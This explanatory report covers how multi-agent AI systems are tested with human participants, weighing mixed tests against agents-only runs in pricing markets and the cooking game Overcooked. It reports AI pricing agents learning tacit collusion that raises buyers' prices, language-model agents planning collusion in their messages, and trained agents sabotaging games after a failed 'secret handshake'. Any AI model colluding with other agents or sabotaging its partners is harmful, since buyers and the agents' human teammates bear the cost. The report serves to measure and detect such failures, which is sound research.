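# Testing multi-agent AI systems with human participants for coordination and collusion failures

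## What is tested, and why people are put into the test

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that act in the same environment, so each agent's choices change what the others can achieve. Examples include the pricing programs of rival shops, self-driving cars on the same road, and language-model assistants that split an office task. Developers usually test such a system with an agents-only run, in which AI agents fill every role. A mixed test gives some of the roles to people, whose choices also affect the agents' results.

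The two methods can give very different results for the same agent. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, trained pricing agents for a simulated market in which no buyer would pay more than 4. The average price was 3.97 when two agents competed with each other. It was 2.61 when one agent competed with one human seller, about the same as the 2.48 for two human sellers. Someone who saw only the first figure would have expected near-monopoly prices wherever a firm used the agent.

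### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal cannot fit their actions together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in America, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Either rule works if everyone on the road follows it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed twice. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication between agents to prevent much of this miscoordination, except where there is no time to communicate or communication costs too much.

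Conflict, in their sense, arises between agents whose goals only partly overlap. In a shared fishery, the standard example, each boat gains by catching more, but together the boats empty the lake. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that put 15 language models in charge of a simulated fishery, a pasture and a pollution limit, even the most advanced models prevented the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

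Collusion is cooperation among some parties that harms others. When German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 on, profit margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to keep prices up. The evidence is indirect because the algorithms are proprietary and researchers could not observe them, as Werner points out.

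This report covers miscoordination and collusion. "Coordination failure" here means any case in which agents or people would gain from acting together but fail to, which is slightly broader than miscoordination. It includes some group-contribution games that Hammond and colleagues would class as conflict, because each player does best by letting the others contribute.

### Where the human sits

"Human in the loop" can describe a participant in the environment who sets prices or makes moves under the same rules as the agents and is affected by the result. Werner's human sellers were in this position, and mixed tests are about such participants.

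The phrase can also describe a supervisor, who watches an agent and may override, or replace, the action it recommends. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way. Participants represented firms. Some could hand pricing over to a collusive algorithm at the start of a series of rounds, and others received its recommendations and could override them. In both cases, prices were lower than when participants set every price themselves. So a supervisor can change the market outcome as much as a rival seller can, and an agents-only run with the same algorithm would include neither.

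Some audits of language-model agents use people as judges, who read transcripts afterwards and mark them as collusive or innocent. These judges affect the score but not what happens during the test.

### A market with two sellers

Most of the economic terms in this field can be worked out by hand in Werner's market. Each of the 60 buyers wants one unit and will pay at most 4. Two sellers with no costs each name a whole-number price from 0 to 5. All the buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

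If both sellers charge 4, each earns 120. No other price gives the two of them more in total, which makes 4 the monopoly price. But a seller who drops to 3 while the other stays at 4 serves all 60 buyers and earns 180. At 3 the temptation is still there: sharing the market earns 90 and undercutting to 2 earns 120. At 1 it is gone, because each seller earns 30 and a price of 0 earns nothing. Werner uses 1 as the competitive price. (With two sellers a price of 2 is also stable, since cutting to 1 leaves the undercutter with 60 either way. With three sellers it is not, and Werner wanted one benchmark for both markets.)

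Two self-interested sellers cannot hold the price at 4 in a single round, but they can if the game is repeated. After every round of Werner's experiment there was a 95% chance of another one with the same rivals, so a full series, which economists call a supergame, could be expected to last 20 rounds. If both sellers charge 4 until somebody undercuts, and 1 from then on, a seller who never undercuts can expect to earn 2,400 over the series. One who undercuts at the start gets 180 in the first round and 30 in each later round, or about 750 in all. With these profits, the threat of the lower price is enough to deter undercutting as long as the chance of another round is at least 40%.

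Prices held up in this way are a case of tacit collusion. The sellers don't communicate or make an agreement, and each only reacts to what the other did before. Werner's agents learned a milder version of the same threat, with their own long-run profit as their only goal. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which an agent keeps a table of the estimated value of each price in each situation and updates it after every round. The agent that Werner selected for the experiments charges 4 after a round in which everyone charged 4, drops to 1 after any undercutting, and returns to 4 once everyone has charged 1. Game theorists call this pattern win-stay lose-shift. A single rival who undercuts such an agent earns 180 in that round and at most 30 in the next, for a total of at most 210, compared with 240 from two rounds of cooperation.

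### Self-play and cross-play

The agents found this rule in self-play, in which each learned against copies of itself or against agents learning alongside it. Self-play is among the most common ways to train agents for shared environments, and it produced the programs that beat people at Go and chess. Werner cites those successes in favour of self-play but grants that pricing is a different kind of game.

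Hammond and colleagues explain that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain minimum result against any opponent. When the players have common interests, however, there can be many good solutions that are incompatible with each other. One such solution is a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to divide a task and works only if the partners share it. *ConventionPlay* (2026) gives the example of two agents that must talk to each other and can use either English or French, as long as both use the same language. In self-play, an agent's partners always share its convention, so its score does not show that the choice was arbitrary.

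Cross-play is the usual check. According to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), researchers normally carry it out by pairing agents from independent training runs. The scores go into a table with a row and a column for every agent. The diagonal holds each agent's score with its own training partner, and the other cells hold its scores with agents from other runs, so private conventions show up as high scores on the diagonal and low scores elsewhere. This pattern became famous through Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a limited number of hints. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) recounts that agents that scored well together in Hanabi failed with partners from separate training runs.

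Self-play does not always end this way. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports a cross-play test in which driving agents from five independent training runs did about as well with agents from other runs as with their own partners, in every pair of cities. Perhaps driving leaves less room than a card game for conventions that only training partners share, but a test with other partners is still needed to find out whether agents depend on them.

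### How an agents-only run can mislead

An agents-only run is the right test for a system that will contain only agents. Some guidance addresses roughly that case. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write for organisations that control every agent they deploy. They concentrate on interactions between agents, though they acknowledge that real deployments will include people as supervisors and team members. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing* also describes a technique for systems in which several AI agents interact, and lists as one of the technique's limitations that a test environment may miss some of the complexity of deployment.

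Many environments, however, mix humans and AI agents. Chen and colleagues found in 2016 that only about a third of the sellers of Amazon's most popular products used a pricing algorithm. The share has probably grown since, but a pricing agent is still likely to face human rivals. A project at HeiCAD, the University of Düsseldorf's centre for AI and data science, started from the observation that researchers had found raised prices only where algorithms competed exclusively with other algorithms.

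In such environments, an agents-only run can mislead because its agents share habits that people lack. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, took pricing agents that had learned to collude and matched them with rivals from other training runs. Collusion consistently broke down because the agents had fitted their behaviour to one particular rival, and they fell back to the competitive outcome of a single-round game. Further learning could restore the high prices, but only after more rounds than a real market is likely to allow. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) describes several later studies with similar results. Collusion between algorithms typically takes millions of rounds of training and tends to depend on rivals with matching algorithms, so earlier findings of collusion may overstate the danger.

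Cross-play between agents exposes habits specific to one training run, but it is much worse at exposing habits that a whole family of agents shares. In Werner's 100 best-performing results from two-seller training, all the agents had learned the same win-stay lose-shift rule. Any two of them would keep charging 4 when paired, and a cross-play table would show no weakness. Collusion did break down when Eschenbaum and colleagues paired agents with new rivals, and the difference probably has something to do with the size of the game. Their sellers had around 20 prices to choose from, compared with six for Werner's, which leaves more room for peculiar strategies. They also found that collusion could survive a change of rival once they restricted what an agent could react to. Language-model agents raise a similar worry because agents built on similar models tend to have the same weaknesses, which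 Reid and colleagues call "monoculture collapse".

An agents-only run also leaves out how people react to the agents. Werner's participants knew which seller was an algorithm but had to work out its rule from the prices. Some then cooperated at a price of 4. Others undercut the agent each time it came back to 4, and a smaller group stayed at 1. The agent was frozen, meaning that it kept the strategy from its training and learned nothing during the test, so only the participants adjusted. Undercutting was an odd choice in a two-seller market, because it earned 210 every two rounds, compared with 240 for cooperating. An agent that had learned its best reply would not undercut like that, so a collection of well-trained agents, however varied, is unlikely to include one that does.

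Agents-only tests can err in either direction, so a tester cannot correct them by always discounting the result. Werner's two-seller market suggests that they overstate collusion, and Hanabi that they overstate teamwork. *The Convention Gap* (2026) adds evidence on teamwork from the cooking game Overcooked, where agents trained through self-play failed with human partners. But *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learning agents with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting in any one round but both do better if both cooperate. The agents often relied on different strategies from the people and tended to cooperate less, most of all when cooperation was risky, so a tester who had watched only the agents would have expected too little cooperation.

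## How a mixed test is designed and measured

Comparing a mixed test with an agents-only run can show whether the agents-only run overstates or hides a problem, but only if everything apart from the presence of human participants stays the same, including the rules, the pay and the length of play. Most of the design steps below are meant to keep those conditions equal. Many come from experimental economics, where researchers have long used them to study people playing against each other.

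### The environment and the composition grid

The environment has to be simple enough for people to learn in a few minutes and for the tester to calculate the outcome under full competition or perfect teamwork. It also has to make the failure being tested possible. Werner used a market with only six possible prices. This was much less realistic than earlier pricing simulations, but it meant that the agent's strategy fits into a few lines and participants could finish a session in about half an hour.

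The choice of environment determines both the skills tested and the human's role. In *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed, Escape Room Simulation*, the human is closer to a supervisor than to a fellow player, directing a team of agents that search rooms for keys. The tester can adjust how much the agents do on their own and how much of their activity the human can observe.

The next step is to choose the mix of people and agents. A composition grid lists the possible mixes, from all people to all agents, and the tester runs the same game with each. For a market with two sellers, the grid has three cells: two people, one person with one agent, and two agents. A market with three sellers has four cells. Comparing the mixed cell with the agents-only cell shows what the agents-only run missed, and comparing it with the all-human cell shows what changes when an agent replaces a person.

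The all-human cell is worth including even though it contains no AI. Without it, a poor result in the mixed cell is hard to interpret, because the task may simply be hard for everybody.

The number of possible mixes grows quickly when there are several kinds of agent. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put small language models from four companies into a market with four sellers and ran 11 of the 35 possible mixes, 20 times each. Adding people as a fifth kind of player would bring the total to 70. Two sellers running OpenAI's GPT-5 nano were enough to keep prices from settling, whichever model ran the other two. So a tester who fills every agent seat with the same model may get a result that holds only for that model. Running all 70 mixes is impractical with people in the test, so the tester has to pick the ones that are likely in deployment.

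### Frozen or learning agents

A frozen agent gives every participant the same opponent, so differences in their results come from the participants. But the test can't show how people and agents would adapt to each other over time.

Werner's agent lost little by not learning during the experiment. Its table has 216 cells, one for each combination of six prices and 36 situations, and Q-learning updates one cell per round. Each participant played 53 rounds, so even a learning agent could have revised at most a quarter of its table against one person, and most of those cells only once. Werner argues that firms would also train such agents in a simulated market first, because they learn too slowly to be trained in a real one.

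Werner's frozen agent reacts to the previous round's prices, but in the first round there are none. Werner had it start as if training had just ended, so it always opened at the last price it charged in training.

An agent built on a frozen language model can still adapt through what it reads. Lee's agents saw a table of the last 20 rounds and two short notes they had written to themselves, a plan and a lesson. If such notes carry over from one participant to the next, the second participant meets an agent that the first has influenced. A tester who wants a frozen agent therefore has to fix the model and clear the agent's memory between participants.

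### Instructions, pay and practice

Participants need the same instructions in every cell of the grid, apart from what they are told about the agents. A later section covers the effects of revealing which players are agents. Werner's participants had to answer control questions before they started, and anyone who gave three wrong answers to a question saw an extra explanation. These checks reduce the risk that a tester mistakes confusion about the rules for a failure to cooperate.

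Pay gives people a reason to care about the outcome. Werner paid participants €11.30 on average, including €4 for showing up. The rest depended on their profits in one supergame, picked at random afterwards. Because any supergame might count, participants had a reason to take each one seriously, even after good luck in the first.

Because an agent has no use for money, people may treat it more harshly than a human rival, believing that nobody loses by it. Werner therefore gave each agent's profits to another participant, who made no decisions, and told the active players about this. Undercutting an agent then cost a real person money, just as undercutting a human seller did. The control requires many extra participants. In the cell with one person and one agent, half of the 64 participants did nothing but collect the agent's earnings.

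Human participants need practice because the agents are already fully trained. When two people competed in Werner's market, the average price rose from 2.14 in the first supergame to 2.75 in the second and 2.84 in the third. A test that stopped after the first supergame would have made people look much worse at colluding than they are after half an hour. Werner also ran extra sessions with six supergames to check whether three were enough.

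Some failures take hundreds of rounds to appear. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018), an algorithm and a person each chose how much to produce, and collusion formed only after about 400 rounds. In the experiment used for comparison, collusion between two people took about 800 rounds, so a 50-round session would have missed it in both cases.

### Stopping, rematching and registration

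If people knew that round 20 was the last, they could undercut in it without fear of retaliation. Since everyone would expect undercutting in round 20 anyway, the threat of it would not deter undercutting in round 19, and so on back to the first round. A random stopping rule such as Werner's prevents this because players never know which round will be the last. After each round there was a 95% chance of another, so people had the same incentive to value future profits as Werner's agents had in training, where a profit one round later counted for 95% as much.

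With random stopping, some sessions could run much longer than others by chance. Werner drew the lengths in advance (25, 17 and 11 rounds) and used the same three in every session, so differences in length could not explain differences between cells.

The tester rematches people between supergames. Under Werner's rule, no two participants met in more than one supergame, and the participants knew this. Otherwise, a player might cooperate in the first supergame to earn a reputation for the second, and the test would measure a longer game than the one the agents had trained for.

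As the last step before the sessions begin, the tester registers the hypotheses and statistical tests. A mixed test produces many numbers, such as prices and profits in early and late rounds and in each cell, and some will differ by chance. Registration stops the tester from choosing the comparison after seeing the data. Werner registered the prediction that collusion would increase with the share of sellers using an algorithm. In the two-seller market, prices were similar with one agent and with none, which clearly counts as a failure of the hypothesis because the prediction was on record.

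### Three measures and their blind spots

The collusion index places a market on a scale from competition to monopoly:

collusion index = (observed price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

In Werner's two-seller market, the competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. Markets with one person and one agent had an average price of 2.61, which gives a score of (2.61 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 0.54. Markets with two people score 0.49, and those with two agents score 0.99. These scores depend on which price is treated as competitive. If it were 2, which is equally stable, the mixed market would score about 0.3 and the all-human market just over 0.2, while the all-agent market would stay at 0.99.

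In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Lee applies the same price formula to language-model sellers, but the main index uses profits instead of prices. The two indices can differ widely. Buyers in this market can choose not to buy, so sellers lose profit if they charge more than the monopoly price. Under Lee's demand formula, four sellers who all charge 2.70 earn about as much as four who charge the competitive price of 1.33. Their profit index is close to 0, which suggests competition, although buyers pay about twice the competitive price. Their price index is 1.9. Lee reports both indices because this occurred in the markets with only GPT-5 nano sellers, which captured none of the extra profit from monopoly even though their prices had drifted above the monopoly level.

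Neither version of the index shows how the markets are spread around the average. If half the markets are at 4 and half at 1, the index is the same as if all of them are at 2.5, but a regulator would care about the difference. The index also doesn't show what keeps the price up. Sellers may punish undercutting, or they may never have discovered that undercutting pays. Werner checked this for the agents-only runs and found that in 81.4% of those with two sellers, the agents had learned strategies that made undercutting unprofitable.

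For cooperative games, the usual measure is the agent's self-play score minus its score with people. A large gap suggests that the agent relies on habits that people don't share. But a small gap doesn't make an agent a good partner. An agent that scores 200 with its copy and 120 with people has a larger gap than one that scores 110 and 100, yet people do better with the first. The gap may also arise because people press keys more slowly than the agent or misread the screen, in which case a pair of people would score badly too. This is another reason to include the all-human cell and to report the raw scores along with the difference.

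Regret measures how much a group loses compared with the best joint outcome. If F is the value that the whole group is supposed to maximise, x\* the best combination of choices and x the combination that the players actually chose, then

regret = F(x\*) − F(x)

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits language-model agents that are meant to work together on tasks such as assigning software jobs. It defines a coalition of two or more agents as collusive if the coalition's choices lower the shared value by at least a set amount while the other players' choices are held at a baseline. In a mixed test, people could make some of the other players' choices.

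When the best outcome is unknown, as it often is in practice, Nakamura and colleagues compare with a run of the same system without collusion, so any faults in that run affect the measure. Regret also doesn't distinguish coordination failures from collusion. The shared value falls when two agents pick the same job by mistake, and also when they conspire to avoid the hard one. Reading the agents' messages can help tell the two failures apart, but messages can also mislead. Nakamura and colleagues found that some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose harmless actions, and that some collusion showed up only in the messages or only in the actions. They recommend measuring both.

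Regret also depends on whose gains count towards F. In Werner's market, all 60 buyers get their unit at any price up to 4, so a higher price only moves money from buyers to sellers. If F adds up everyone's gains equally, regret is zero even at the monopoly price. The collusion index is a better measure than regret for a market like this.

### Why participants are not independent observations

Participants who can influence each other, directly or through other participants, belong to one matching group. For example, if Anna undercuts Ben in the first supergame, Ben may become wary and undercut Carla in the second. Anna has then affected Carla's result without ever meeting her. Because results within a group tend to resemble each other, a test with 60 people provides fewer than 60 independent pieces of evidence.

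The design effect shows how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people in a matching group, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. When ρ is 0, members of a group are no more alike than people from different groups, and when it is 1, their results are identical. With groups of 6 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.5, so 60 people provide as much information as 60 / 2.5 = 24 independent ones.

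With ρ = 0.3, ten groups can never provide more information than about 33 independent people, however large the groups are, so a tester with money to spend should recruit more groups rather than larger ones. Werner avoids having to estimate ρ by averaging the prices within each matching group and treating each average as one observation. A single dropout can also remove a whole group from the data. When one participant left because of technical problems, Werner had to exclude that person's entire matching group.

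Frozen agents do not learn, so in the markets with only one active person, nothing carries over from one participant to another. Each person therefore counts as an independent observation.

The number of observations matters most for rare failures. If a failure occurs in a share p of groups, the chance of seeing none in n independent groups is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence:

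p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 groups, p is about 14%, and with 7 it is about 35%, so an agent that makes one group in three fail could pass a 7-group test without a single failure. The table applies the formula to each cell of Werner's grid, as if the tester had found no failures.

| Players | Participants | Independent observations | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people | 60 | 10 | 26% |
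| 1 person, 1 agent | 64 | 32 | 9% |
| 2 agents | none | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 people | 63 | 7 | 35% |
| 2 people, 1 agent | 63 | 7 | 35% |
| 1 person, 2 agents | 63 | 21 | 13% |
| 3 agents | none | 1,000 | 0.3% |

To rule out a failure rate above 1%, a tester needs 299 groups with no failures. With six people in each group, a single cell requires about 1,800 participants, which would cost about €20,000 at Werner's average pay. The main advantage of agents-only runs is that a tester can repeat them many times. Werner simulated 10 million markets of each size while looking for good training settings, and each simulation took seconds. The low rates in the agents-only rows apply only to markets of agents, but a tester can use agents-only runs to find the situations in which agents fail and then test those situations with participants.

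### Software

Werner programmed the experiment in oTree, an open-source framework for interactive experiments that participants play in a web browser. It handles groups, rounds and payoffs well and suits a pricing game, where a frozen agent is only a lookup table. But oTree and Empirica, a similar framework, were built for groups of people, and adding a language-model agent that chats takes considerable extra programming.

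*Through the Lens of Human-Human Collaboration* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open platform for this purpose, presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. Researchers can allow private or group chat, or switch chat off. They can show or hide a dashboard with the other players' money and progress, restrict how players bargain, rename the agents and delay their replies. Agents receive regular summaries of what a person in their position would know, and the platform rejects any move the rules don't allow. These two measures keep an agent from doing well merely because it has better access to the game.

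Yao and colleagues tried the platform on two classic games. In Shape Factory, each player can make one shape cheaply but needs other shapes to fill orders, so players have to trade. The 16 participants each played with five agents based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. All of them took part in two experiments, with eight people in each condition.

One experiment switched chat off. People then ended with more money on average, $406 compared with $366, and completed more trades, perhaps because they spent less time haggling. The other experiment hid the dashboard, which made almost no difference to the people ($377 compared with $375), but the agents' average fell from $254 to $218. An agents-only run could have shown that the agents depended on the dashboard, but not that people managed without it. With only eight people per condition, chance could easily explain the $41 gain from switching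 chat off, which is about the size of its standard error.

In the game Hidden Profile, three players choose a pilot from three candidates. The best candidate looks worse until the players share what each of them alone has read. A different set of 16 participants each played with two agents. For eight participants, the agents spoke only in reply to the person. For the other eight, the agents considered every 30 seconds whether to speak.

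Yao and colleagues report a team accuracy of 16.7% with the more active agents and 8.3% with the passive ones. These figures probably count all three votes in each of the eight teams, because they match 4 and 2 correct votes out of 24, whereas a share of eight teams would be a multiple of 12.5%. If so, the difference is two votes, and two thirds of the voters were agents. Yao and colleagues present these studies as a demonstration that the platform works and do not claim that the findings generalise, which seems right.

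Two other platforms, Deliberate Lab and Pairit, do a similar job. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) report that 88 experimenters created 597 experiments on Deliberate Lab in its first year of public access, with 9,195 participant entries. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) used it to study groups that divided money between charities with a language model as facilitator. Pairit (Ju and Aral, 2026) lets researchers describe a whole experiment, including the mix of people and agents, in a single file that other laboratories can inspect and reuse. Published comparisons of these tools come from the tools' own developers, so they deserve some caution. Ju and Aral, who co-founded the company behind Pairit, give it full marks in every row of their table.

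### What language-model agents add to the difficulty

Werner's agent and the participants exchanged nothing except prices. Once agents can talk, several new things can spoil the comparison between cells.

Early agents on Deliberate Lab replied to nearly every message, and later agents running on faster models answered so quickly that they dominated the conversation. Qian and colleagues added an option for agents to decline to reply and a typing speed in words per minute. Slowing an agent down makes it easier to compare with a person, but it also removes the speed that users would experience in deployment. If speed might contribute to a failure, the tester should run the agent both with and without the delay.

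An agent's writing style can also reveal that it is an AI. In pilot tests, Yao and colleagues' agents wrote too formally, repeated themselves and forgot earlier parts of the conversation. On Deliberate Lab, agents that saw names such as "Anonymous Bear" sometimes answered with puns and emojis. Both teams changed their prompts to suppress these behaviors, but the Shape Factory participants still rated the agents as machine-like. Researchers may therefore fail to hide which players are agents, and every edit that makes an agent sound more human also makes it less like the agent a company would deploy.

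Finally, the agent may change after the test. Anyone with a copy of Werner's table can run the same agent again, but a commercial language model runs on its provider's computers, and the provider can update or withdraw it. Pairit records the model's identifier, settings, instructions and raw output for every call, so others can check what happened. Ju and Aral acknowledge that repeating a published result may still require the same version of the model, which other laboratories may not be able to get.

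## Cooperative games in which agents fail with human partners

Much of the evidence about agents as human teammates comes from the cooking video game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adapted the game for tests with one person and one agent. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts over 700 papers that use the game to study zero-shot coordination, or teamwork with a partner the agent has never met.

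### How two cooks block each other

Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. To serve a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step a cook can move one square, stand still or use the object in front of them. A game often lasts 400 steps, or about a minute.

Two cooks can't stand on the same square, so a badly placed partner is an obstacle. This matters a lot in Coordination Ring, a kitchen with a ring-shaped corridor that has the onions and dishes in one corner and the pots in the opposite one. The direction of travel is a convention the cooks need to share, because if one walks clockwise and the other anticlockwise, they meet head-on and one has to back up.

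The original game has four other kitchens. Cramped Room is a small room where cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a separate side and could work alone, but one side is better placed for serving and the other for fetching onions. In Forced Coordination, one cook has the onions and dishes while the other has the pots and the serving counter, so neither can serve a soup alone. Counter Circuit is a larger ring around a long counter, and cooks save time by passing onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it.

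### Two conventions that fail together

Zhang and colleagues also use a simpler game, in which two players score only if they are both on the same one of two goals, A and B. Suppose that each player has to choose without seeing the other's choice, and that a meeting earns one point:

| | Partner goes to A | Partner goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent goes to B | 0 | 1 |

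One self-play run may produce an agent that always goes to A, and another may produce one that always goes to B. Each agent gets a perfect score of 1 with a copy of itself, but they score 0 with each other. Self-play also can't show which agent would do better with people. If 70% of people go to A, the A agent averages 0.7 with them and the B agent averages 0.3.

If the players can see each other move, an agent that waits to see where its partner is going and then follows would score with anyone who makes a choice. Two copies of this agent would wait for each other and score 0, so a developer who picked agents by their self-play scores would reject the one that works best with people.

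### The 2019 trial

Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to suit competitive games better than cooperative ones, because a human mistake helps an opponent but hurts a partner. In their cooperative example, an agent tries for 8 points, which requires the human to make the best move. If the human makes a mistake, both players get 1.

To test this idea without recruiting a person for every game, Carroll and colleagues built models that imitate human players. They recorded pairs of people playing through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. After dropping unfinished games and those with very low scores, they had between 12 and 17 long games for each kitchen. They then used a method called behaviour cloning, in which a small neural network learned to predict a player's next action from 64 facts about the situation, such as the position of the nearest onion. The resulting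 models sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so they added a rule that made a model act at random after three steps in the same place. Some researchers now use language models to imitate human players.

They split the recordings in half and trained a separate model on each half. One model was available for training agents, and the other stood in for the human in the tests. In three kitchens, most of these models did about as well when paired with copies of themselves as an average person did. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so the tests in those two kitchens used a poor imitation of a person.

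Carroll and colleagues mainly compared a self-play agent with two others. The population agent trained in a group of three, where altered copies of the best agent regularly replaced the worst. The human-aware agent trained with the imitation model, though in most kitchens it started with self-play.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with their training partners, but they struggled with the stand-in to match even an agent that copied human play. The human-aware agent did much better, although it fell short of an agent that had trained with the stand-in itself.

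Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one of the three agents in all five kitchens. The human-aware agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about matched the better of them in the other two. Across all kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). In some cases it did significantly better with a person than two people did together. Carroll and colleagues plot the average scores but do not list them.

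The advantage was smaller than in the tests with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people adapt to an agent and the stand-in can't. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same path, even when somebody was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. If so, the self-play score overestimated how good a partner the agent was, and the score with the stand-in underestimated it. However, the two sets of results come from slightly different agents, because Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings after the human trial and reran only the simulations.

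The result with human participants is also less reliable than it appears. Many participants hardly tried to cook and instead watched the agent or got in its way. They knew that their partner was an AI, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that they were testing its limits. The published result excludes 41 of about 300 games. With all games included, the human-aware agent's advantage over the self-play agent is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The analysis also seems to treat each person's five games as independent observations. The trial still suggests that training with a model of people helps, but probably only modestly.

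### What the failures looked like

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents only used the top pot. When a person filled the bottom pot instead, the agent stood waiting for them to deliver a soup from the top one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually moved in a fixed direction for each part of the task and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. The human-aware agent was more flexible. It took the shortest path when carrying a dish to the pot, even if someone was in the way, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

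In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) report odder failures from playing with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, including the human-aware one. If a person left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, agents stood still in a corner or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it back, although they were capable of every step needed for the next soup. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023), participants similarly complained that two agents often blocked them or "just stood around the onions and did nothing".

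An agent that keeps to one route may be following a different convention from its partner's, but standing in a corner or repeatedly moving the same onion is hard to explain that way.

### Training with more varied partners

If agents fail because they know only one kind of partner, an obvious remedy is to train them with many kinds. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues proposed a simple way to do this, called fictitious co-play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. A developer trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves copies of each at several stages of training. A new agent then trains with all the copies. The early ones play badly, so the new agent also practices with less skilled partners. The method needs no recordings of people playing, and later trials often include it for comparison.

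Different starting points don't guarantee different conventions, though. Two agents may divide the work the same way and differ only in their paths to the pot. A measure that compares their actions step by step would still count them as very different. Sarkar and colleagues therefore measure how well two agents score together. Their method, CoMeDi, builds a collection of conventions in which each new one has to score well with a copy of itself and badly with those already in the collection.

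Rewarding bad scores has a side effect. An agent can learn a sort of secret handshake, such as putting a plate in an odd place, and then ruin the game if its partner doesn't respond. This lowers its score with other agents even if its strategy is the same as theirs. CoMeDi discourages the trick by starting some training games with a random mix of moves from both conventions and then switching to self-play without notice. An agent that sabotages the game after a failed handshake now loses points with its own partner too. Training maximises

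self-play score − α × score with the most compatible earlier convention + β × score after a mixed start

where α and β are weights that the developer chooses. Sarkar and colleagues tried this in a small game where stepping off a line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed starts (β = 0), a player stepped off the line in 16% of the games between conventions. With β at 0.25 or more, this never happened.

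In the human trial, 25 people played in Coordination Ring with a CoMeDi agent and three other agents. Teams with the CoMeDi agent averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for a version without mixed starts, 2.24 for an agent whose training partners differed only in their actions, and 2.08 for a self-play agent. People who played with an expert human partner averaged 3.25. The CoMeDi agent's lead over the other agents is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but its lead over the human expert is less certain (p = 0.045).

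Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, worried that an agent could do well on average across its training partners and still fail with some of them. Their method, COLE, adds agents to a population over time, training each new agent mostly with those that cooperate badly with the rest. In their trial, 130 students each played ten one-minute games, five with COLE and five with one of four other agents. Teams with COLE scored higher in Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Cramped Room, every agent except the self-play one did about equally well. In Coordination Ring, COLE scored slightly lower than MEP, another agent trained with deliberately varied partners.

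### Generated partners and new kitchens

A fixed collection of partners may still leave out the ones an agent would struggle with. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, therefore generate new partners during training. They first train a model on 100,000 simulated games between cooperative agents. The model learns to turn a short list of numbers into a way of playing, so changing the numbers produces a new partner. A second program, the adversary, then searches for the numbers that produce the partners the learning agent struggles with most.

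If the adversary only tried to lower the team's score, it could choose partners that do nothing. When Chaudhary and colleagues tried this, it mostly produced partners that scored badly, including one that stood in a corner. Their full method, GOAT, uses regret instead:

regret = partner's score with its own copy − partner's score with the learning agent

A partner that stands in a corner scores 0 with its copy and perhaps 0 with the agent, so its regret is 0 and the adversary has no reason to choose it. A partner that scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60. It can clearly cook, so the agent has something to learn from it. (This is a different measure from the regret in the previous section.)

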